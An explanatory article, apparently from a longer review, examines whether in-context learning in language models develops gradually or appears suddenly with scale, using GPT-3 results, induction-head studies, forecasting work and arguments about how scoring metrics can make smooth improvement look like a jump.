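# In-context learning: gradual development or sudden emergence?

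## In-context learning and the definition of emergence as a sudden jump

In-context learning is a language model's use of information in its prompt to do a task, or to predict text better, without any change to the model itself. The term became common after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and showed it translating, answering trivia questions and doing short sums after a handful of examples. Researchers disagree about how the ability arises. On the sudden-jump account, small models lack it altogether, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it from the small models. On the gradual account, it builds up over training and with model size, in a way that researchers can measure and extrapolate. They disagree partly about the facts, and partly because they measure in-context learning in two quite different ways and use "emergent"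 in at least three senses.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give a very small example of a prompt that calls for in-context learning:

```
hello->bonjour
thank you->merci
goodbye->
```

A capable model continues with "au revoir". Nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation, so the model has to infer that the arrow separates an input from an output, that every line shows the same relation, that the relation is "French for", and that the third line should be completed in the same way. The answer does not appear in the prompt either, so the model has to draw on what it learned earlier.

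The two worked lines also fit other patterns, such as a list of French greetings in which the third entry is "salut", or an arbitrary code that happens to start with two French words. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) makes the same point about English and Spanish sentence pairs: a few pairs do not fully specify how to translate, but a model translates anyway because its training gives it strong expectations about what such a list means. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, then continues in line with it. This may not count as "learning", but Brown and colleagues meant their term to cover both learning a new task from the prompt and only recognising a task from its training.

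### Tokens, training and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine its calculations. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. The parameters don't change while the model processes a prompt like the one above. Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training.

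"Scale" can mean the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates this computation at about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text, so doubling the parameters on the same text roughly doubles the computation.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts is the loss, where lower is better. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 2.30 nats if it gave one tenth. An average improvement of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about one and a half times the probability it gave before.

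Nearly all the models in this debate are transformers, networks built in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from selected earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, if a news story has mentioned "Marguerite Oyelaran" once, an induction head makes "Oyelaran" more likely after the next "Marguerite".

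### Two ways to measure in-context learning

Brown and colleagues measured performance on named tasks. Their few-shot prompts contained worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by one case for the model to complete. One-shot prompts contained a single example, and zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction in plain language. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

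The in-context gain is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, and it estimates how much the examples added. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2% few-shot and 64.3% zero-shot, a gain of 6.9 percentage points. Because most of the few-shot score was achieved without examples, that score alone is little evidence of learning from them. The subtraction also removes the benefit of following an instruction in the prompt, although that counts as in-context learning by the definition above. The gain can be negative, as in some cases Xie and colleagues found in their synthetic data, where zero-shot prompting beat few-shot prompting.

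The other measure does not require tasks. Kaplan and colleagues recorded the loss at each position in passages of 1,024 tokens and found that it falls roughly as a power law, so every doubling of the distance from the start of the passage cuts the loss by about the same proportion. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reduced this to a single in-context learning score, which is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, averaged over many texts. (They subtract in the opposite order, so their scores are negative.) They admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token, the language and type of document are usually clear, and the 500th token is near the end of a 512-token passage.

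This measure includes much more than learning from worked examples, since it counts anything in the earlier text that makes the later text easier to predict, even the spelling of a character's name. Lampinen and colleagues defend this breadth, counting any case where context lowers the loss in a non-trivial way as in-context learning. One such case is working out whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase in a sentence about one not fitting into the other. They consider few-shot prompting a narrow special case in which the useful relations are parallel from line to line.

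A model can improve on one measure and stand still on the other. Suppose that somebody saves three checkpoints of the same model and tests each on ordinary web pages and on a hundred translation prompts of the "hello->bonjour" kind, with these invented results:

| Checkpoint | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | In-context learning score | Zero-shot accuracy | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
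| Early | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2% | 3% |
| Late | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 20% | 61% |

Between the early and middle checkpoints, the model learns to reuse names and phrases from earlier in a document. This helps a lot at the 500th token, where there is plenty to reuse, but less at the 50th. It doesn't help with the translation prompts, because "au revoir" does not appear in the prompt. Between the middle and late checkpoints, the model learns French vocabulary and becomes good at continuing a list by the relation that its lines share, so few-shot accuracy rises sharply. Meanwhile, better general knowledge lowers the loss at both positions by the same amount, so the score, which is the difference between the two losses, does not change.

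Real models show a similar separation. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) separately disabled induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models of between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads output a compact code for the task that the examples demonstrate, and a model given that code in its calculations can do the task without the demonstrations. Because some heads do both jobs to some degree, a cleaner version of the experiment spared the strongest heads of one kind while disabling the other. In this version, few-shot accuracy, averaged over 19 tasks, dropped markedly without the function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling heads picked at random.

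The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens gave the reverse result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads harmed it more than removing the other kind, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that researchers should stop using one name for both measures. Because they intervened on the models rather than only looking for correlations, their result is good evidence that the two measures depend on partly different mechanisms, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

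Whether in-context learning appears to grow with model size can depend on how it is measured. Brown and colleagues found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance often widens in larger models. Olsson and colleagues found an in-context learning score of roughly 0.4 nats in models ranging from one with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. Their larger models did predict better at every position, but they gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score only measures improvement after the 50th. Olsson and colleagues add that the same 0.4-nat improvement is probably harder to achieve when the starting loss is lower. A constant score therefore does not show that large and small models are equally good at using context.

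### Emergence as Wei and colleagues define it

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition of emergence that most papers on language models cite. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is ...". Wei, Tay and colleagues write that, on a graph of performance against scale, "performance is near-random until a certain critical threshold of scale is reached", and then climbs to well above chance. Such abilities "would not have been directly predicted by extrapolating a scaling law" from the smaller models. These are three separate conditions, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

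Whether a small model lacks an ability depends on what the tester counts as having it. If only a fully correct sum counts, a model that gets four of five digits right is scored as unable to add.

The requirement of near-random performance is stricter. Chance is 25% on a question with four options and close to zero on open-ended arithmetic. If successively larger models score 32%, 41%, 50% and 60% on a four-option test, the results don't fit the definition, because the curve has no flat stretch at the level of chance. But the definition sets no minimum speed for the rise once it starts. How sudden a rise looks depends partly on how many models there are to plot. The two largest of the eight GPT-3 models have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a steady climb between them and a sudden jump at 100 billion would produce the same two points on the graph.

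Wei and colleagues introduce unpredictability with the word "thus", as though it followed from the ability's absence in smaller models. Scores at chance are indeed useless for forecasting, because they show no trend to extrapolate.

Some other measurement on the same small models might still help predict the jump. On six tasks, Wei and colleagues themselves found that the loss on the correct answers improved across model sizes at which accuracy stayed near chance, although this did not let them predict the size at which accuracy would start to rise. Whether a jump is predictable therefore depends on the measurement and the forecasting method, and better ones can make an unpredictable jump predictable.

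Each point on these graphs is a separate model, plotted by scale, so the curve compares models of different sizes rather than following one model through training. A sudden change across model sizes does not imply a sudden change during training, or vice versa. For example, in Olsson and colleagues' models with two or more layers, the in-context learning score improves abruptly early in training, as induction heads form, but the finished models have similar scores regardless of size.

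Wei and colleagues also do not treat the threshold for an ability as fixed. Better training data might lower it, and parameter count does not always track training computation. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but took a similar amount of computation to train.

For few-shot tasks such as three-digit arithmetic, Wei and colleagues plot the few-shot score rather than the in-context gain. This choice matters most for the dispute over in-context learning, because a jump in that score could come from better use of the examples or from knowledge that would have raised the zero-shot score just as much. They come closer to the gain when they discuss prompting techniques. They call a technique emergent if it doesn't improve on a baseline until models are large enough. To apply that test to worked examples, with zero-shot prompting as the baseline, we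 would check whether the gain stays at zero or below up to some scale.

### Emergence as implicit learning

Many authors use "emergent" more loosely, for anything a model learns from next-token prediction without being trained specifically for it. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, call in-context learning emergent because it "arises without specialized training data or objectives". In the same sentence they credit scaling and cite Wei and colleagues, so they use both meanings at once. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, count at least four uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models, and remark that "learned properties" would work equally well for one of them.

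In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025, revised 2026) contrast this usage with Wei and colleagues' sudden jumps. They write that in-context learning "does not necessarily require abrupt improvements". Someone can therefore call it emergent in the loose sense and still think it develops gradually. This is a point about vocabulary and doesn't show that in-context learning is in fact gradual. Berti and colleagues blur this somewhat by later describing in-context learning as "the gradual development of capabilities", which would make it gradual by definition when only measurements can show whether it is. They also report work in which in-context learning appears partway through training and later recedes, a pattern that "gradual" describes poorly.

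### Emergence as a new internal mechanism

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that both uses of the term require too little. They draw on complexity science, where a system has emergent properties if a shorter description, with fewer and larger-scale variables, is enough to predict its behaviour. Their standard example is a fluid, whose flow an engineer can predict from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure without tracking individual molecules. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explains a behaviour without reference to individual weights.

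The shape of the performance curve drops out of this definition. "There is no requirement for discontinuity", they write of emergence in general. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- a new organisation appears as the system gains components, and permits a simpler description;
- the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation permits a new description;
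- the model forms compressed internal representations and exploits them;
- it finds a new internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities;
- capabilities that arise from one task help with different ones.

Their list of features of emergence includes rapid change, but only when it comes with a new organisation. A jump alone is not enough. As a counterexample, they describe a computer program that doesn't work until the programmer adds the final control loop. Performance then jumps, but nobody would call the result emergent.

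Training makes the standard harder to meet. It adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous amount of human text, so it may have built an impressive skill piece by piece, with no simpler organisation underneath. Test scores cannot show whether that simpler organisation exists. Krakauer and colleagues also distrust the comparison with melting or boiling, because temperature is one quantity, whereas "scale" on a graph stands for many interdependent parameters and a large amount of training text.

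Their best-known candidate for emergence involves no scaling. A transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. This is the right kind of evidence by their standard, but they hesitate to call it emergence because a later analysis described the representation as a large bag of heuristics, and because they think the evidence that it drives the model's predictions is weak.

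Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and propose testing whether a compact circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit can explain the behaviour without the detail of the weights. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested this way. Induction heads meet the standard better than most candidates. Their rule can be stated in one sentence, and when Olsson and colleagues removed them from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score disappeared. For large models their evidence was mainly correlational, and Yin and Steinhardt's results are evidence against extending the claim from that score to few-shot accuracy.

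A definition based on mechanisms also has a practical drawback. A developer may want to predict whether the next model will do something the present one cannot. Finding a compact circuit in that next model answers a different question, usually after the model already exists.

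## What the gradual account predicts and what would count against it

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, write that in-context learning "develops gradually and predictably, following a describable scaling law". That sentence combines three claims, and each can be true or false separately:

- improvement is smooth across model sizes;
- improvement is smooth over the training of a single model;
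- someone can forecast the improvement before it happens.

Niu and colleagues fitted a scaling law that relates a model's best accuracy at translating single words to its number of parameters, using models they had already tested. A good fit supports the claim that accuracy changes smoothly with model size, which is easily confused with the claim that it can be forecast. To support the claim about forecasting, they would have had to fit the curve to the smaller models and state its prediction for the largest one before testing it.

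| | Gradual account predicts | Sudden-jump account predicts | Evidence against the gradual account | Evidence against the sudden-jump account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across model sizes | Scores climb from the smallest models upward | Scores stay at chance up to some size, then climb well above it | Most of the climb happens within a small increase in size, such as a doubling | Small models score above chance, and each larger one does a little better |
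| Over training | Scores climb through much of training | Most of the climb takes a small fraction of training | Frequent checkpoints place most of the climb in, say, 1% of training | Frequent checkpoints show a climb that lasts for a third or half of training |
| Forecasting | Smaller models or earlier checkpoints reveal when the ability will arrive | They do not | Forecasts fixed in advance miss, or come only once the climb has begun | Forecasts fixed in advance come true on new models, with few false alarms |

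The row on training goes beyond Wei and colleagues. It comes from work on phase changes, which are sudden changes during training, by Olsson and colleagues, among others.

One successful forecast of an ability would refute the claim that no method can forecast it, but the failure of one method would not settle the question. Wei and colleagues make a narrower claim, which rules out only extrapolation from smaller models. The claim that some method can forecast the ability is harder to refute until its supporters name the method.

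A finding that learning was gradual or sudden also applies only to the ability tested. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a model that gradually learned to predict how a sequence continues from its earlier values. Later in the same training run, the model suddenly developed associative recall, the ability to retrieve something it saw earlier in the context.

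### Abrupt changes that someone can forecast

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) splits emergence into sharpness, or how quickly a change happens, and unpredictability, or how little anyone could have known about the change before it began.

Induction heads form abruptly, but Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when. A model trains in steps, also called updates, and adjusts its parameters once per step after processing a batch of text. The batch size is the number of passages in the batch, and the context size is the number of tokens in each passage. Their fitted formula is:

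```
steps until induction heads form = e^13.26 / (batch size^0.37 × context size^0.62)
```

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per batch, the formula predicts about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size lowers the prediction to about 2,200. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and predicted and observed times (counted in tokens) correlated at 0.986. However, Aoyama and colleagues mostly checked the formula against the runs they had used to fit it, and a correlation over such a wide range of settings can be high even when the errors on single runs are sizeable.

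Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets a stricter standard. A forecast should state how much warning it gives and how uncertain it is, give no warning for models that never acquire the ability, and prove correct on new runs after the forecaster has fixed every detail. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings, so the formula above would predict the same step for all of them, but they acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The formation of a previous-token head, which attends to the token before the current one and supplies information that an induction head needs, came a median of 975 steps before induction. It predicted the order in which the runs would acquire induction almost perfectly. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected a change already under way.

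Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to ten new runs with a wider model and ten with a different artificial language. The models learned induction within the forecast interval in all ten of the wider-model runs and nine of the ten runs with the different language. In a language where looking one token back was useful for other reasons, the signal raised a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn induction. Requiring an early change in behaviour at the same time removed those false alarms. This is good evidence that an abrupt change can be forecast, though it covers one ability in very small models, and Howe knew in advance which internal component to watch.

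That component may itself appear without warning. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical theory of how a one-layer network learns to copy the previous token, the operation Howe used as a warning sign. With standard attention, the copying solution takes over abruptly at a critical amount of training data. Lavie and colleagues call its onset "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities", because nothing measurable changes beforehand. With linear attention, a simplified form, copying sharpens gradually.

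Yet their theory does predict where the abrupt change falls. The critical amount of data grows roughly as L × (ln L)², where L is the length of the sequence, and their experiments agree. An engineer who watched only the measurements would get no warning, while one who had the equation could calculate the threshold in advance. (They compared networks trained on different amounts of data, so their result doesn't directly describe one network over time.)

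A smooth change can also surprise people. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Anyone who measures the height of the jumps can predict the success. For many real tasks, though, nobody knows what to measure in place of height, and an exact forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which new tasks it will solve. Even an ability that develops over half of training is unforeseen if nobody had reason to expect it to start.

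### A jump in models of every size

Olsson and colleagues write that one would naively expect in-context learning to improve gradually over training and with model size. Their in-context learning score followed neither pattern. It jumped early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to its final level of about 0.4.

The result is strong evidence against smooth improvement in that score over training. It is not evidence for emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense, because the small models acquire the ability too, and in the same way. One-layer models never acquire it, so there is a threshold between one layer and two, but a developer who enlarges a modern language model will never cross it.

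A jump during training can, however, produce an apparent jump across model sizes if training stops too soon. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of openly published models with many saved checkpoints. On a simple repetition task, larger models succeeded earlier on average. When training ended at step 143,000, some of the smallest had not succeeded, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes had. Someone who tested only the finished models could conclude that the small ones were unable to learn the task, when they might only have needed more training. Training them for longer would help to settle this.

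### Controls for a deciding experiment

A continuous metric keeps us from mistaking a threshold in the scoring for one in the model, the error that Schaeffer and colleagues blame for most reported jumps. But it can also show improvement before the model has learned the skill. A model that learns only that the answer to a sum is a number will give the right answer a higher probability, although it can't yet add, so it is safer to report accuracy as well. When Niu and colleagues tested whether models could copy random tokens, they saw a jump on both kinds of metric.

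Experiments need several random seeds because a seed fixes a model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data, and these random choices can determine whether the model acquires an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the same task can show a smooth trend across sizes with one seed and a jump with another. With one run per size, a researcher can mistake a lucky run for the effect of scale. Averaging over seeds can make sudden changes look gradual, since ten jumps at different times average out to a gentle slope. Researchers should therefore show the individual curves alongside the average.

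Subtracting zero-shot accuracy from few-shot accuracy helps distinguish better use of examples from general improvement. Suppose few-shot accuracy jumps from 10% to 50% between two models, while zero-shot accuracy goes from 8% to 48%. The in-context gain is two percentage points in both models, so the benefit of the examples has not changed.

Tasks that cannot have been in the training data guard against memorisation. Larger models tend to memorise more, so recalled answers could make performance rise with scale without any in-context learning. Krakauer and colleagues note that claims of emergence assume, among other things, that the answers were not memorised. Niu and colleagues built several tasks from randomly chosen tokens, such as repeating a meaningless sequence or picking out the second item in each list. The exact prompts are almost certainly new to the model, but such tasks test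 little beyond spotting patterns. Translation also needs vocabulary from training, so experimenters cannot rule out that some of the answers appeared there in a similar form.

### How checkpoint spacing creates a jump

The remaining control is closely spaced checkpoints. Suppose that a model's accuracy on some task is zero until step 5,300, rises by one percentage point every five steps, and levels off at 80% at step 5,700. The rise is perfectly even and takes 400 steps. One researcher has checkpoints every 100 steps, and another has them every 1,000:

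| Training step | Checkpoints every 100 steps | Checkpoints every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 5,300 | 0% | – |
| 5,400 | 20% | – |
| 5,500 | 40% | – |
| 5,600 | 60% | – |
| 5,700 | 80% | – |
| 6,000 | 80% | 80% |

The second researcher sees a single jump from 0% to 80%, just as they would if the model had changed in one step. From these checkpoints, they can conclude only that the rise took no more than 1,000 steps.

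Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a change look slower than it was. If the second researcher's checkpoints had fallen at steps 4,500, 5,500 and 6,500, they would have shown 0%, 40% and 80%, which looks like a steady climb over 2,000 steps. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, there is a 40% chance that one lands inside a 400-step rise and makes it look gradual.

Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. Niu and colleagues found that the jump in copying falls between steps 512 and 1,000. They suggest that it may look abrupt only because there are no checkpoints in between, and they ask for more frequent ones. Other models are less suited to testing this. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the first checkpoint of OLMo, another open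 model family, comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to catch the change.

### Whether "gradual" can be wrong

One objection to these examples is that no observation could count against the gradual account if "gradual" only means that there is a slope. Training changes a model in small steps, so any jump will appear as a slope if the checkpoints are close enough together and the metric is continuous.

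The objection succeeds against that meaning of "gradual", so supporters of the gradual account need a better one. They can define it by the share of training that the rise takes up. The hypothetical 400-step rise is perfectly smooth up close, but it would take up only 0.3% of Pythia's 143,000 steps, which is abrupt by any reasonable standard. This definition also limits how much finer checkpoints could change the verdict on copying in Pythia. Howe measured how much better the models predict a random sequence when it repeats, and found that this advantage rose from 0.02 nats at step 512 to 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint he tested, at about step 1,000. That increase took at most 488 steps, about 0.3% of training.

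It is also useful to consider how much warning the rise gives. In Olsson and colleagues' large models, the phase change came about 1–2% of the way through training, so it was brief compared with the whole run. But it lasted from about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about as long as all the training before it. A team that tested the model often enough would have had time to notice the change and stop training. There is no agreed cut-off between gradual and abrupt on either measure, so researchers have to choose one before they look at the results.

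Across model sizes, the equivalent of width is the factor by which scale grows while the ability develops. Schaeffer and colleagues use a numerical measure of sharpness from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. It divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical change from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared change). Five models that score 2%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 60% get an emergence score of about 37, while five that climb evenly from 2% to 60% get 4. The formula doesn't include the sizes of the models, so the first five would get 37 whether the last was twice or a hundred times as large as the one before it. That difference matters to a developer whose next model will use ten times the computation of the present one, because an ability that develops over a twofold increase could be absent from the present model and fully developed in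 the next.

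## Comparisons of models of different sizes

### In-context gain in GPT-3's eight models

Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each and tested them all on the same 42 benchmarks. Average zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. But an average over 42 benchmarks can look smooth even if several of them contain jumps, and Brown and colleagues warn against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark.

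Individual tests are more informative. The table below gives the in-context gain on four of them, in percentage points, calculated from the scores Brown and colleagues report for each model. SuperGLUE is a suite of eight language-understanding tests. In the cycled-letters task, the model must turn a rotated word such as "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably". The analogies come from the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

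| Parameters | SuperGLUE average | Cycled letters | SAT analogies | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 9.6 | 4.0 | −5.1 | 0.1 |
| 350 million | 8.8 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 760 million | 10.0 | 7.9 | −2.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.4 | 14.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.2 | 16.1 | −1.6 | 0.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.3 | 20.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 13 billion | 12.5 | 25.1 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
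| 175 billion | 15.0 | 34.2 | 11.5 | 46.2 |

The cycled-letters task fits the gradual account well. The gain from examples grows with almost every increase in model size and has no flat stretch. Nearly all of the few-shot score depends on the examples, because even the largest model solved fewer than 4% of the items without them. The SuperGLUE gain also grows, though slowly and unevenly.

On the SAT analogies, the gain from examples stays near zero up to 13 billion parameters and then reaches 11.5 points. With only 374 questions, a difference of two or three points is noise, but 11.5 points is probably too large to be noise. Zero-shot accuracy rises from 36% to 54% over the eight sizes, with only small dips. So the models' use of examples may have changed suddenly, while their accuracy without examples had been improving all along. In three-digit addition, the gain stays below one point up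 to 6.7 billion parameters, then rises to 7 and 46 points at the next two sizes.

Whether the in-context gain grew smoothly depends on the task. It also depends on how the gain changed between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a 13-fold range in which Brown and colleagues had no models.

The gain from examples needs careful interpretation. Word in Context (WiC), one of the SuperGLUE tests, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest model scored 0% without examples and, on the test set, 49% with them, which is about what guessing would give. It learned from the examples to answer in the expected form and apparently nothing else, yet this adds six or seven points to its average gain on SuperGLUE. On two-digit addition, the gain fell from 40 points at 13 billion parameters to 23 at 175 billion. The largest model gained less because it already scored 77% without examples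 and could gain at most 23 points, not because it was worse at using them.

Examples can also lower accuracy. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, and worked examples in a fill-in-the-blank format show it that the answer is exactly one word. These examples raised the largest model's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

### The jumps reported in 2022

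Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) noted in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that loss improves predictably with scale, but individual abilities sometimes don't. Their main example was GPT-3's few-shot accuracy at three-digit addition. It was about 1% or less for every model up to 6.7 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

They see no contradiction between the two patterns. Any one task makes up a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text barely moves, just as the weather on a given day varies more than the seasonal average. This explains how performance on a task could jump without noticeably changing the loss, but not why it would jump at a particular model size.

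Their second example was Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters, on MMLU, an exam with four-option questions on 57 subjects. Gopher scored 60%, while every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%. Random guessing would score 25%. In the third example, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% for a Google model with 68 billion parameters to 13% for one with 138 billion. It had improved very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size. This example covers by far the narrowest range of sizes, a factor of two, but the rise is only seven percentage points.

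Wei and colleagues collected many more cases later that year. These are most of the few-shot tasks they list individually, with the smallest model that did clearly better than chance:

| Few-shot task | Model family | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classification | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
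| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Mapping concepts such as directions onto a text grid | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
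| WiC | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

In seven of these nine rows, the successful model is the largest in its family. Several smaller models failed in each case, so it is fairly well established that performance stays flat at chance across the smaller sizes. The shape of the rise is unknown because only one model scores above chance. In the Gopher family, that model is about 40 times as large as the next smaller one tested.

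The three MMLU rows also show that parameter count is a poor threshold, since Chinchilla reached the same point with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. TruthfulQA uses questions that were selected because GPT-3 models got them wrong, so the failure of those models at every size is partly a result of how the test was made.

WiC is the best example of a surprising result from scaling. After GPT-3 failed it, Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same general type of architecture as GPT-3, at a larger scale.

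These thresholds describe particular models from 2020 to 2022. They are still useful evidence about how abilities appear, but not about how large a model has to be. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because of more training text and better filtering. Today's leading models do three-digit addition easily. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested choosing the right sense of an English word, a skill close to the one WiC tests, and found no statistically significant difference between the best systems on 4,861 test items.

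### How a smooth change can look like a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. They start with a simple mathematical model. Suppose that the loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly, as a power of the number of parameters N, and that the answer is L tokens long:

```
loss per token           = (N / c)^α        (c is a constant; α is negative)
chance a token is right  = exp(−loss per token)
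exact-match accuracy     ≈ (chance a token is right)^L
expected wrong tokens    ≈ L × (1 − chance a token is right)
```

The second line follows from the definition of loss as a negative logarithm. The third assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this assumption is false, but consider it close enough to reproduce the published curves. They also don't require a power law, since any smooth improvement would work.

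Exact match gives a mark only if every token is right, so it raises the per-token probability to the power of L. For an answer of five tokens:

| Chance each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the second and third rows, accuracy rises from 70% to 90% on each token and from 17% to 59% on whole answers. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had suddenly learned to add. The number of wrong tokens falls in direct proportion to the per-token improvement, so Schaeffer and colleagues prefer a measure of this kind, token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

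Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer may be a single token. A model usually gets one mark if it gives the right option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. With two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.45 or 0.49 gets no mark, while one that gives it 0.51 gets full marks. The Brier score, here the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls steadily for these three probabilities, from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24.

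The mathematical model proves that smooth improvement can look like a jump, but not that real models improve smoothly on the task. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the loss per token falls about 34-fold, from 0.69 to 0.02 nats. Loss on general text falls far more slowly as models grow, so the explanation requires models to improve much faster at arithmetic than at predicting text as a whole. That may well happen, but researchers would still want to be able to forecast this faster improvement.

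### Why small test sets hide small abilities

The second part of the argument is that a small test can miss improvement before the jump, which makes the curve look flat. Suppose a model gets each of five tokens right a quarter of the time. Its true exact-match accuracy is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. On a test of 100 items, it has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of scoring zero. A larger model with three times the true accuracy, 0.3%, still has a 74% chance of scoring zero. A researcher would need about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer from the first model.

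Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems for each arithmetic task, enough to show some gradual improvement. On three-digit addition with examples, their six smallest models got 3, 9, 6, 11, 15 and 18 answers right, in order of size. Always answering 999, the most common sum of two numbers between 0 and 999, would get about two right on average. The smallest model was therefore close to chance, but accuracy generally rose with size, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model was well above chance. All six scores are below 1%, so the increase is hard to see on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%.

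### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

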